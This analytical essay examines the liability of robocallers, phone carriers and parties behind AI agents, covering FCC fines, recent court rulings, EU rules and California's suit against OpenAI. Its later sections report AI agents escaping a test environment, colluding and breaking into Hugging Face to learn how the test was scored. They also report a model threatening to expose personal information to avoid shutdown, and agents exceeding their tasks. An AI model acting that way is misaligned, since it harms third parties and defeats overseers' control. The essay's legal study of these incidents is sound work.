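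It is still unclear how many insurers will use the forms. Jergler reported in July 2026 that more of them were asking state regulators for permission to do so, but that the effect would not be known until customers renewed their policies. If the exclusions become common, more small companies will be like the platform with $25,000, with only their own assets to pay large claims. Insurers could instead cover only companies that check their customers and keep records. That would protect victims and give companies a reason to take care, provided insurers could tell whether the checks worked.

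## Whether penalties deter callers and intermediaries

Liability prevents harm only if people expect to pay. Economists usually analyse deterrence with a model that Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which a person breaks the law if he gains more from it than he expects to lose in penalties. For a fine, the expected loss is the product of three numbers:

expected penalty = chance of being held to account × sum imposed × share collected

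If callers and intermediaries are very unlikely to be fined, or if almost none of the fine is collected, the expected penalty is close to zero, however large the sum that regulators announce and headlines repeat.

### What the model predicts for a caller and a carrier

Kramer paid $150 for the recording and later put the cost of the whole operation at about $500. The FCC fined him $6 million, about 12,000 times as much. But deterrence depends on what a caller believes beforehand. If Kramer had expected an even chance of being caught, his expected penalty would have been $3 million if he thought the government would collect the full fine, and zero if he thought it would collect nothing. He also seems to have believed, wrongly, that nobody could trace the call.

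The model fits Kramer imperfectly. He also risked prison, which a state can impose on someone with no money. He said he wanted the robocall to attract attention, so a well-publicised fine may have bothered him less than it would an ordinary fraudster.

The calculation is very different for a carrier. Internet phone companies typically charge around half a cent a minute for calls within the United States, so a 30-second message brings in about a quarter of a cent. At that price, Lingo would have earned roughly $10 from the 3,978 calls the FCC attributed to it, and it settled for $1 million. A $1,000 penalty for one call cancels the revenue from 400,000 calls, and the $2,500 penalty the FCC has proposed for inadequate customer checks would cancel the revenue from a million. On these figures, a carrier should refuse any call with even a tiny chance of leading to a fine.

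But carriers set policies for all their traffic rather than deciding call by call. Lingo accepted a one-page form from Life instead of checking the numbers Life used, and a policy like that saves staff time. Suppose that proper checks would cost a carrier $200,000 a year. Suppose also that the FCC has a 10 per cent chance each year of bringing a case over 2,000 of the carrier's calls, and that the carrier can settle for half the proposed fine, as Lingo did. The chances in this table are invented.

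| Party | Chance of a penalty | Sum imposed | Share collected | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller who can pay | 50% | $6 million | 100% | $3 million |
| Caller who never pays | 50% | $6 million | 0% | $0 |
| Carrier fined $1,000 a call | 10% | $2 million | 50% | $100,000 |
| Carrier fined $2,500 a call | 10% | $5 million | 50% | $250,000 |
| Shell company with no assets | 10% | $5 million | 0% | $0 |

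At $1,000 a call, the carrier saves money by skipping the checks. At $2,500 it does them, which supports the FCC's proposal. But if the chance of a case is only 3 per cent, the expected penalty at the higher rate falls to $75,000 and the carrier skips the checks again. The real chance may well be low. In 2024 the FCC proposed only one fine, Kramer's, under the statutory provisions on robocalls, unwanted sales calls and spoofing. It brought the Lingo case under its separate call-signing rules.

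### What the government has collected

Kramer appears to have paid nothing. According to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, he said he would not pay the $22,500 that the federal court had awarded the three voters. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email. He had also refused to pay the $6 million fine, which the FCC referred to the Justice Department in December 2024. Lawyers for the voters said they would consider further action if he did not pay the award.

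His refusal is typical. Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790* describes records that the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2019 under the Freedom of Information Act. Since 2015, the FCC had ordered people to pay $208.4 million for breaking robocall and telemarketing rules, and the government had collected $6,790, or about three cents for every $1,000. At that rate, the government would collect about $195 of Kramer's fine, slightly more than he paid for the recording.

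The rate is somewhat unfair to the FCC, because a single $120 million fine made up more than half the total and the government had had only about a year to collect it. But collection did not improve later. According to an FCC report quoted by Commsrisk, a website about telecoms fraud, the Justice Department collected no penalties from referred robocall cases in 2022 or the first 11 months of 2023. The FCC told Congress that neither it nor the attorney general collected any in 2024. Lingo's $1 million settlement does not contradict this, because it concerned the call-signing rules.

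The Federal Trade Commission had collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion it had won over unwanted calls, or about 8 per cent, according to Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* (2019). That rate was low, but better than the FCC's. One likely reason for the difference is that the FTC can sue and ask a judge to freeze a defendant's assets at the start of a case. The FCC completes its own investigation first, and the money may be gone by the time the Justice Department receives the case.

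The FCC's report to Congress lists ten cases with unpaid penalties that it had referred to the Justice Department since 2018. The department sometimes sues, and in 2024 it won a $9.9 million judgment in one of the ten cases, against Scott Rhodes, who had made thousands of spoofed robocalls. After winning a judgment, however, the department still has to find assets to seize.

The $120 million fine also shows a weakness in per-call penalties. The FCC imposed it on Adrian Abramovich, who had made up to 98 million calls in three months, according to Techdirt. That is a little over a dollar per call, compared with $626 for each of Kramer's 9,581 calls. FCC staff can verify only a small part of a huge campaign, so the largest callers pay the least per call, when deterrence calls for the opposite.

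Kramer also had a recent warning. In 2021 the FCC proposed fining two conservative activists, John Burkman and Jacob Wohl, $5.1 million for 1,141 election robocalls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Record $5 Million TCPA Fine for 1,100 Prerecorded Election Robocalls* (2021) describes it as the largest per-call fine in the agency's history. The FCC imposed a fine in 2023 and referred the unpaid debt to the Justice Department that July, six months before the New Hampshire calls. A political consultant could easily have known about the case. It did not deter Kramer, but his is a single case, and any consultants it did deter would not appear in any record.

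### Whether the FCC can impose a fine without a jury

Since 2024, companies have also disputed the FCC's power to fine anyone. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil suits that courts of law traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose penalties for securities fraud through in-house hearings. The Court reasoned that such penalties punish people rather than only restoring what someone lost, and that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud claims that juries have long decided. Simington cited this decision when he refused to approve the Telnyx fine.

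The Court considered the FCC's fines in a dispute over location data that four mobile carriers had sold through middlemen without protecting it properly. In 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a fined company has two options. It can pay and ask an appeals court to review the fine, but that court has no jury and largely defers to the FCC on the facts. Or it can wait for the Justice Department to sue, in which case a jury considers everything afresh.

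The carriers paid and appealed. They argued that the system made them give up a jury trial to be sure of a court hearing, because the Justice Department might never sue if they refused to pay. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, and two others ruled for the FCC against the remaining carriers.

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure, eight to one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency may make initial findings without a jury if a jury can reconsider them before anyone has to pay. The FCC's fines pass this test because they are not binding. An unpaid fine accrues no interest or further penalty, and the FCC may not hold it against the company in other proceedings. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) points out that the FCC also cannot seize assets or garnish income to collect the fine.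 The fine's only legal effect is to let the Justice Department sue within five years.

The FCC can therefore still issue fines, but the threat behind them is much weaker. Its orders had told the carriers that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, and companies had long taken such language literally. The government now accepts that they can wait for a lawsuit without legal consequences, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, remarked sarcastically that the fines had apparently been voluntary all along. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about juries but dissented because he would have given the carriers their money back. He wrote that they had paid in the good-faith belief that they had to.

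The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay, though it notes that a trial is expensive and can damage a company's reputation. This could weaken fines where they used to work best, against large phone companies that have assets. The four mobile carriers paid about $196 million between them, whereas robocallers had paid $6,790 in four years. Large phone companies told the Court that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator", but some may be more willing to do so now that the Court has declared the orders non-binding.

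Kramer therefore broke no legal duty by ignoring the $6 million fine. The Justice Department has until the end of September 2029 to sue him, but it could not rely on the FCC's findings. His admissions to investigators would help, but the department would have to persuade a jury, and one jury has already heard his story and acquitted him, although on different charges and under a stricter standard of proof. The $22,500 award is a binding court judgment, so the voters can ask the court to enforce it against his property and may well collect before the government does.

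### Removing a carrier from the network

The FCC can avoid the collection problem by disconnecting a carrier instead of fining it. Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies that have filed their anti-robocall plans in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, so removal effectively cuts a company off from the American phone network, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025). The penalty is the loss of the company's future business, and in the model the share collected is close to 100 per cent because other carriers enforce it by blocking the company's calls.

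The FCC's Enforcement Bureau normally starts by ordering a company to correct its filing or explain why it should stay in the database. If the company does neither, the bureau removes it, and other carriers have two days to block its traffic. The removed company can file again only if two FCC bureaus approve, according to an FCC news release.

The bureau uses a slower procedure for particular illegal calls. It notifies the carrier, which must investigate and stop the calls. If the carrier does not, the bureau issues an initial order and then a final one, and 30 days after the final order the carriers directly downstream must stop accepting its calls. Lingo received such a notice, as did Veriwave Telco in April 2024 over robocalls about a "National Tax Relief Program". Veriwave never replied, and the bureau took three months to issue the initial order.

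*FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reported that the FCC had removed more than 1,400 companies from the database since January 2025. The FCC removed nearly all of them in August 2025, from a group of 2,411 that it had told in December 2024 to fix deficient filings. It first removed 185 companies that had appeared in at least one traceback, and then more than 1,200 others. Later removals were much smaller. The FCC cut off 14 companies on 2 September 2026 (FCC, 2026), and in October it banned a provider called Mexico IP Phone for using deceptive methods (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*).

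The 1,400 are therefore mostly companies that neglected their paperwork. Some of them surely carried illegal calls, but others may have been dormant and so lost nothing when the FCC disconnected them.

The eight companies that the FCC removed on 13 November 2026 are a better test, because they had ignored repeated traceback requests and so prevented investigators from following calls any further. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force had sent one of them, Advantage Investors, a warning letter in August 2025 about failures over its database filing or its response to tracebacks. A year later the FCC sent a formal order, *In the Matter of Advantage Investors LLC* (2026), to nine companies, including all eight it later removed. The removals came 78 days after the order and 15 months after the letter.

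Delay matters because a carrier keeps earning money until it is removed. At a quarter of a cent per call, a carrier that handled a million 30-second robocalls a day would take in about $195,000 in 78 days. Removal may do little to deter an owner who plans to abandon the company anyway, since it mainly sets the date the company closes.

For an established carrier, being blocked by other carriers is a much greater threat than a fine. Lingo had lawful customers and years of business to lose, and in February 2024 the FCC had warned it that other carriers might soon be allowed to block all its traffic. Lingo may have been willing to settle more because of that threat than because of the proposed $2 million fine.

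### New names, honest customers and foreign callers

Removal is weak mainly because a company's owners can start again under another name. They need the FCC's permission to restore the old company, but a new one registered to a friend may not look connected to it. One of the ten unpaid fines covers ten companies with names such as Virtual Telecom, Geist Telecom and Mobi Telecom. In May 2024 the FCC published a warning about "Royal Tiger", a group of people and companies in the United States, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates that repeatedly carried calls impersonating banks and government bodies. The FCC named the people as well as the companies so that carriers could recognise them if they started another company.

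Starting again is also cheap, because the FCC charges only $100 to file in the database. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* sets a base fine of $10,000 for filing false information, but a shell company can ignore that fine as easily as any other. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to screen companies more strictly before they enter the database and require more information from them, according to Wiley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). This would help only if the screening could detect a borrowed identity. It is unclear how many of the 1,400 companies have returned, so it is hard to say how well removal works against determined fraudsters. Carriers would probably deter these fraudsters more by checking who owns the companies that send them calls, as the FCC has also proposed.

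Removal also hurts honest callers. When the FCC removes a company, other carriers must block all of its calls, so a clinic using the same company as a fraudster would have two days to find another. A careless but honest carrier may also lose its business over a faulty filing and then wait for two bureaus to readmit it. This harm is tolerable when a company has a few dozen customers but would be enormous if it had millions, so a large carrier has little reason to believe that the FCC would ever disconnect it. In September 2026 the FCC asked for comments on a public scorecard for robocalls (FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026)), which might put more pressure on companies that care about their reputation.

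The objection that callers will move abroad is weaker. A foreign caller still needs an American carrier to accept the calls, and that carrier can take them directly only from companies in the database. The FCC has little hope of collecting a fine in another country, but it can disconnect the company that brings the calls in. Foreign calls account for fewer than 10 per cent of tracebacks in Rupy's figures, which are not evidence that callers have left in large numbers, although SIM boxes can make foreign calls look domestic.

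### Trends in robocalls and voice fraud

Complaints to the FCC fell for two years after 2021, and then the categories diverged.

| Year | Prerecorded or autodialled calls, and junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | Harmful spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38,657 | 92,043 | 53,763 |
| 2021 | 46,189 | 97,677 | 57,075 |
| 2022 | 39,436 | 70,753 | 39,744 |
| 2023 | 31,042 | 57,917 | 31,594 |
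| 2024 | 33,137 | 73,028 | 29,180 |

Complaints to the FCC about unwanted sales calls rose by 26 per cent in 2024, while those about spoofing continued to fall, to about half their 2021 level. The FCC may count one complaint in several categories, so adding the categories could count it more than once.

The number of calls has changed less. The voicemail company YouMail estimated that Americans received about 55 billion robocalls in 2023 and 52.8 billion in 2024, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders. The 2024 figure averages 4.4 billion a month, compared with the 4.9 billion Techdirt reported for February 2019. In November 2026, Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* still reported billions of illegal robocalls a month.

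Penalties should not be credited with the decline up to 2024. The government collected no robocall fines from 2022 to 2024, apart perhaps from the last weeks of 2023, and the FCC did not begin its mass removals until August 2025. Other explanations fit the dates better. Large carriers had to start signing calls in mid-2021, which made false numbers easier to spot, and some callers responded by renting real numbers. Those callers would then drop out of the spoofing figures while making just as many calls. Fraudsters have also moved to text messages and messaging apps, and people may have stopped bothering to complain.

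Even a sharp fall in illegal calls after the FCC's 2025 removals would not prove deterrence, because disconnecting a carrier that handles a million illegal calls a day may stop those calls without making any other carrier more careful. To detect deterrence, researchers would have to check whether the remaining carriers dropped suspicious customers after the removals. The Industry Traceback Group could also check whether the same recordings soon reappeared through different companies.

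Fraud losses are harder still to interpret. In its April 2026 proposal, the FCC repeated an estimate that scam calls take about $850 million a year from victims. The FTC received reports of $2.95 billion in losses to impostors in 2024, but that includes people deceived by email, text or social media. Neither figure separates cloned voices from human ones. Most victims cannot tell the difference, and a parent who fell for a stranger's crude imitation may prefer to believe it was AI. Reports of AI-voice fraud could therefore rise because people have heard more about it, or stay low because victims don't recognize good clones.

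Voice cloning also weakens the link between the number of calls and the harm they do. A fraudster who can imitate a particular grandson may need ten calls instead of ten thousand. A carrier that failed to vet him would be fined at most $25,000, at $2,500 a call, even if a family had lost its savings. Ten calls are also unlikely to attract the FCC's attention.

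## Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm

Steve Kramer chose the message, the voters and the false number, so every case against him could start from his own decisions. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools, and it can take a harmful step that no person chose. The laws on contracts, negligence and defective products still apply. But many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, and when an agent causes harm, there may be nobody who knew about the harmful step or intended it.

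### The parties behind an agent

A model vendor trains the language model that does the agent's planning. An agent builder combines the model with instructions and tools, then sells the result, perhaps as a purchasing assistant. Tool providers supply what the agent uses, such as price data, web search or payments. The operator gives the agent its goal. The agent may also pass work to other agents, each with its own vendor, builder and operator.

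| Party behind the agent | Nearest party in the robocall | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs' software spoke words that Kramer had written, whereas an agent's model also decides what to do |
| Agent builder | Voice Broadcasting | Voice Broadcasting carried out one order, whereas the builder decides in advance what the agent may do without asking |
| Tool provider | Life and Lingo | The phone companies could not change Kramer's plan, but a tool's data can change the agent's |
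| Operator | Kramer | Kramer chose the harmful act, whereas an operator may have chosen only the goal |
| Other agents | Paul Carpenter | Kramer hired Carpenter himself, but an agent may recruit helpers its operator has never heard of |

An agent can also easily harm its own operator, for instance by wasting the operator's money, whereas the New Hampshire voters were strangers to Kramer.

Reed and colleagues distinguish "goal autonomy", which the user keeps, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has because it works out how to reach the goal. Kramer kept both kinds of autonomy. One could treat an agent's mistakes like an employee's, although Reed and colleagues think agents are harder to predict. An agent may confuse correlation with cause or take risks that its user would refuse. The explanation it gives for a decision may also be unrelated to how it reached the decision.

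Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give some mild examples in *Regulating AI Agents*. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine in the company's office, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. In a simulated company, Claude even threatened to reveal personal information unless managers dropped a plan to shut it down. Models have improved a lot since then, but operators also give them more to do.

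### When nobody intended the harm

Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI in politics. Suppose he had given an agent only that goal, and the agent had come up with the idea of cloning Biden's voice, written the script and picked Kathy Sullivan's number. The FCC's $6 million fine depended on harmful intent, and Kramer could have denied having any. State prosecutors failed to convict him even though he admitted planning the calls, and their case would have been much weaker if the agent had planned them. The voters could probably still have recovered the TCPA's basic $500 per call, which does not depend on intent. But the judge would have lost the reason for tripling their award, which was that Kramer had acted knowingly and wilfully.

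An operator who reads an agent's plan and lets it go ahead is in much the same position as Kramer. An operator who never reads the plan is better off under any rule that bases liability on knowledge, so these rules can discourage operators from checking, just as they can discourage a voice-cloning company from monitoring its customers.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should judge the people who build and use them by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk. This approach works well for compensation but is less suitable for serious crimes, because few people would want to imprison an operator for something he neither planned nor suspected.

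### A purchase based on false data

Suppose a small café chain uses an AI agent to buy its coffee, normally 300 kilograms a month at $15 a kilogram. One night, a market-data service that the agent consults wrongly reports that the price is about to triple. The agent orders a 20-month supply from a wholesaler, 6,000 kilograms for $90,000. Much of the coffee goes stale, and the chain loses $60,000 even after reselling what it can.

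Nobody meant any harm, and everyone has something to say in their own defence:

- The wholesaler received an order through the chain's account, delivered the coffee and wants its money.
- The chain never approved an order of that size. It blames the data service for the false figure and the builder for letting the agent spend $90,000 without asking.
- The builder offered a spending limit, which the chain left blank. It also thinks that a good model would have checked such an odd figure against a second source.
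- The model vendor sells a general model and had never heard of the data service. Its instructions advise builders to require human approval for large payments.
- The data service publishes its figures "for information only" and has no contract with the chain.

The wholesaler has the strongest position. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets software form a binding contract that no person has reviewed. A United Nations model law on automated contracting takes a similar approach. Reed and colleagues note that the model law holds the user to the transaction unless the other side knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A wholesaler that had supplied the chain for years should perhaps have telephoned about an order 20 times the usual size, but a new supplier would have had no reason to.

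Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault had cut off a cryptocurrency exchange's software from outside price data, and the exchange's platform then traded with a customer at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court ruled for the customer. It reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer wrote, so it considered what the customer's programmer had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because its actions are not scripted in advance. It is more practical to ask what the seller ought to have noticed.

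The chain would therefore probably have to pay the wholesaler and then try to recover the money. Its contract with the builder may cap any claim at a year's fees. It has no contract with the model vendor, and without one, courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

The data service is a more promising defendant. American law on negligent misrepresentation lets a business recover financial losses from someone who carelessly supplied false information for its guidance. The claimant must normally belong to the limited group that the supplier meant to guide, so a paid feed for purchasing software would be much more likely to face liability than a free website. On these facts, the chain would probably bear most of the loss. That seems fair if it ignored a spending limit that would have taken a minute to set. If the builder had offered no limit, the builder could have prevented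 the loss most easily, but its contract might still protect it from liability.

A fraudster might also have planted the false price to sell his own coffee. Somebody would then have intended the harm, as with the robocall. But if nobody could find him, the same claims against the same companies would remain.

### Agency law and its limits

In existing agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal must honour contracts that the agent makes with real or apparent authority. Employers are also vicariously liable for their employees' wrongs.

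The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, excludes software from being a principal or an agent because both must be persons. It calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

This makes little difference to contracts or to what a company tells its customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the small-claims tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded the passenger about C$650. Its decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since the airline had put the chatbot on its own website.

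If a clerk carelessly sends a dangerous chemical to the wrong address and it injures someone, the clerk's employer must pay, however well it trained and supervised him. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the injured person generally has to prove that the company itself was careless or that the software was defective. A company can therefore reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with software.

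In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed closing this gap by treating some algorithms like employees, so that a company would be liable for harm caused by those it controls and benefits from. A court would still have to decide when an algorithm had done something wrong. It could ask whether a human doing the same job would have been negligent, which is fairly easy to judge for a misaddressed parcel but harder for work that no human does in the same way.

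Agency law also relies on remedies that do not work against software. A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate his principal or the people he dealt with, and that risk makes him careful. An AI agent owns nothing and cannot owe anyone a duty. Legislators could make it a legal person, but unless someone also gave it money or insurance, the other parties could blame an entity that was unable to pay damages.

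### Negligence, product liability and AB 316

Because the law treats an agent as a tool, a claim against its operator will usually be for negligence. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst doubted that negligence law would work well here, because people who use AI often cannot foresee its errors. This is a real problem for a doctor who relies on software to detect tumours, but less so for an agent's operator, because courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Nobody could have predicted which night the café chain's agent would order 6,000 kilograms of coffee, but anyone who lets software spend money can foresee that it will sometimes buy the wrong thing.

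A court would then ask what precautions the operator took, such as limiting what the agent could spend or requiring a person to approve unusual steps, and whether it had ignored earlier mistakes. Precautions would differ between operators, and so far there are few settled industry practices to compare them with.

Product liability is more useful against the builder and the vendor, but it normally requires an injury or property damage, so the café chain could not rely on it. Someone injured by the misdirected chemical could argue that the agent's design was defective because it lacked a safety check, much as Megan Garcia argued about Character.AI.

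She might even have a claim against a tool provider whose data caused the error. American courts have refused to treat the contents of a book as a product, even when a guide to wild mushrooms led two readers to eat poisonous ones. But they have held makers of inaccurate aeronautical charts liable, because pilots use charts as technical instruments. Data used only by software is more like a chart than a book.

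California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars one defence when a claimant alleges that AI caused her harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. In effect, the law stops companies in the chain from using Matthias's responsibility gap as a defence.

AB 316 does not make anybody liable, though. Defendants can still dispute causation, deny that the harm was foreseeable or point to somebody else's fault. Under California law, the builder of the café chain's agent could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to buy the coffee, but it could still say that the chain left the spending limit blank. The data service did not develop, modify or use the agent, so AB 316 may not stop it from arguing that the agent's independent decision to trust the service's figure was the real cause of the loss.

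AB 316 may have only a modest practical effect, since blaming the computer was never a strong defence and failed when Air Canada tried it. The law should at least save claimants from expensive arguments about how autonomous a system was.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act gives companies duties before anything goes wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues examine how well these duties fit agents. The Act recognises three main roles, each corresponding roughly to one of the parties behind an agent.

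| Role in the Act | Party behind the agent | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model vendor | Document the model and inform the companies that build on it; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce serious risks, such as loss of control |
| Provider of an AI system | Agent builder | If the system is high-risk, manage its risks, make it accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it |
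| Deployer | Operator | If the system is high-risk, follow the instructions, oversee it and watch for problems |
| None | Tool provider | No direct duties |

Much depends on whether an agent is "high-risk". An agent is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or justice. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, an agent still counts as high-risk despite a disclaimer in the builder's terms of service if the builder's other material suggests that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. But the duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

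The Act also assumes that information will flow down the chain. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a vendor cannot foresee every risk that arises when a builder connects the vendor's model to particular tools, while the builder depends on what the vendor discloses. If a customer adapts a system so that it becomes high-risk, the customer takes over the provider's duties, but an amendment that the EU adopted in June 2026 requires the original provider to share documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access. This partly answers the complaint by Cobbe and colleagues that such a customer could never comply. However, the original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses.

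Gardhouse and colleagues consider tool providers perhaps the hardest part of the many hands problem. The EU AI Act regulates models and AI systems, and a price feed or a payment service is usually neither, even though an agent's abilities and risks depend heavily on its tools. The Act therefore relies mainly on contracts between the builders of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms. These contracts can work when a builder picks its suppliers in advance, but they are much less useful when the agent finds a tool by itself while it is working, because nobody will have negotiated a contract.

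Regulating every tool provider would be impractical. The operator of a weather website may not know that an agent is using its forecasts to schedule deliveries. Duties on companies that market their tools specifically for agents would be easier to justify, since those companies know what their customers are building.

European liability law already goes further than the AI Act here. The new Product Liability Directive treats some digital services, such as traffic data for a navigation system, as components of a product. A data provider could therefore be liable for an injury caused by its faulty data, but not for the café chain's lost money.

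Victims cannot sue under the AI Act, so enforcement depends on national authorities and the AI Office, which had about 125 staff in late 2025. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gap the Commission left by withdrawing its separate proposal on AI liability. By then, incidents involving agents had intensified the debate, including over harm done during pre-market testing. The AI Act largely exempts such testing.

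### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the most serious of these incidents, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Unusually, OpenAI had itself trained the models, built the agents, set their tasks and run the test environment, so there was hardly any doubt about which company to hold responsible. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the attack. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, so a prosecutor would have to find a person who had done so intentionally.

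OpenAI investigated the incident itself and also let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway.

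The test's developers are also part of the chain. They had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those given these tasks. This mistake set off the agents' harmful behaviour, so the developers were in a similar position to the data service in the coffee example. They bear little of the blame, since errors in such tests are common and OpenAI was responsible for containing its agents whatever tasks it gave them.

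METR's investigation produced good evidence of what the agents did but much less evidence of whether OpenAI was careless. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse around 1,300 long transcripts, and METR admits these agents were often unreliable. It also admits that in some drafting decisions it took account of the risk that other companies would stop inviting outsiders in.

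A claimant would want to know which safeguards were active, whether OpenAI's training had encouraged this behaviour, and whether its planned fixes would work. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that METR has called for independent investigations into questions like these and thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### California's suit and OpenAI's answer

State attorneys general can demand documents that a guest investigator cannot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards.

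The complaint avoids the problem of intent by focusing on what OpenAI's people did. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI had tested, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it uses in public products, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

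If California can prove the last allegation, it will have a strong argument that OpenAI was careless. Its most striking figure, the more than 80 times OpenAI admits losing control of its agents during testing, is harder to interpret. Incidents before July would show that OpenAI had been warned, but later ones would show only that the danger continued. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents also took data from Australian government websites and that some reached employee records at other organisations.

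OpenAI has responded publicly that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026, Associated Press). A spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it would keep working with Bonta's office. The complaint describes that cooperation very differently, alleging that OpenAI sent mostly public material and redacted documents.

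The point about other labs is a poor defence to a charge of carelessness, because if every major lab knew about the problem, OpenAI could hardly say the attack was unforeseeable. The new safeguards matter more. Bonta wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, and a judge may see less need for one if the company has already made the changes. OpenAI has not publicly argued that its agents, rather than the company, were to blame, and AB 316 might prevent it from doing so in court.

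Bonta's nuisance claim is unusual because a public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, and the break-in had one main victim. California has to argue that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone with a networked computer. The argument has some support in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a state appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. But that danger was already present in many thousands of houses, whereas much of the harm Bonta fears has not happened.

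The claim about misleading statements is more conventional, because it doesn't matter whether an agent or a person carried out the attack. It could also be more expensive, depending on how a court counts violations. The state seeks $2,500 for each one. Counting 80 incidents would produce a penalty of $200,000, and counting each of the 700 agents would produce $1.75 million. Both sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, but counting every misleading communication could produce a far larger one. In 2022 a California court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

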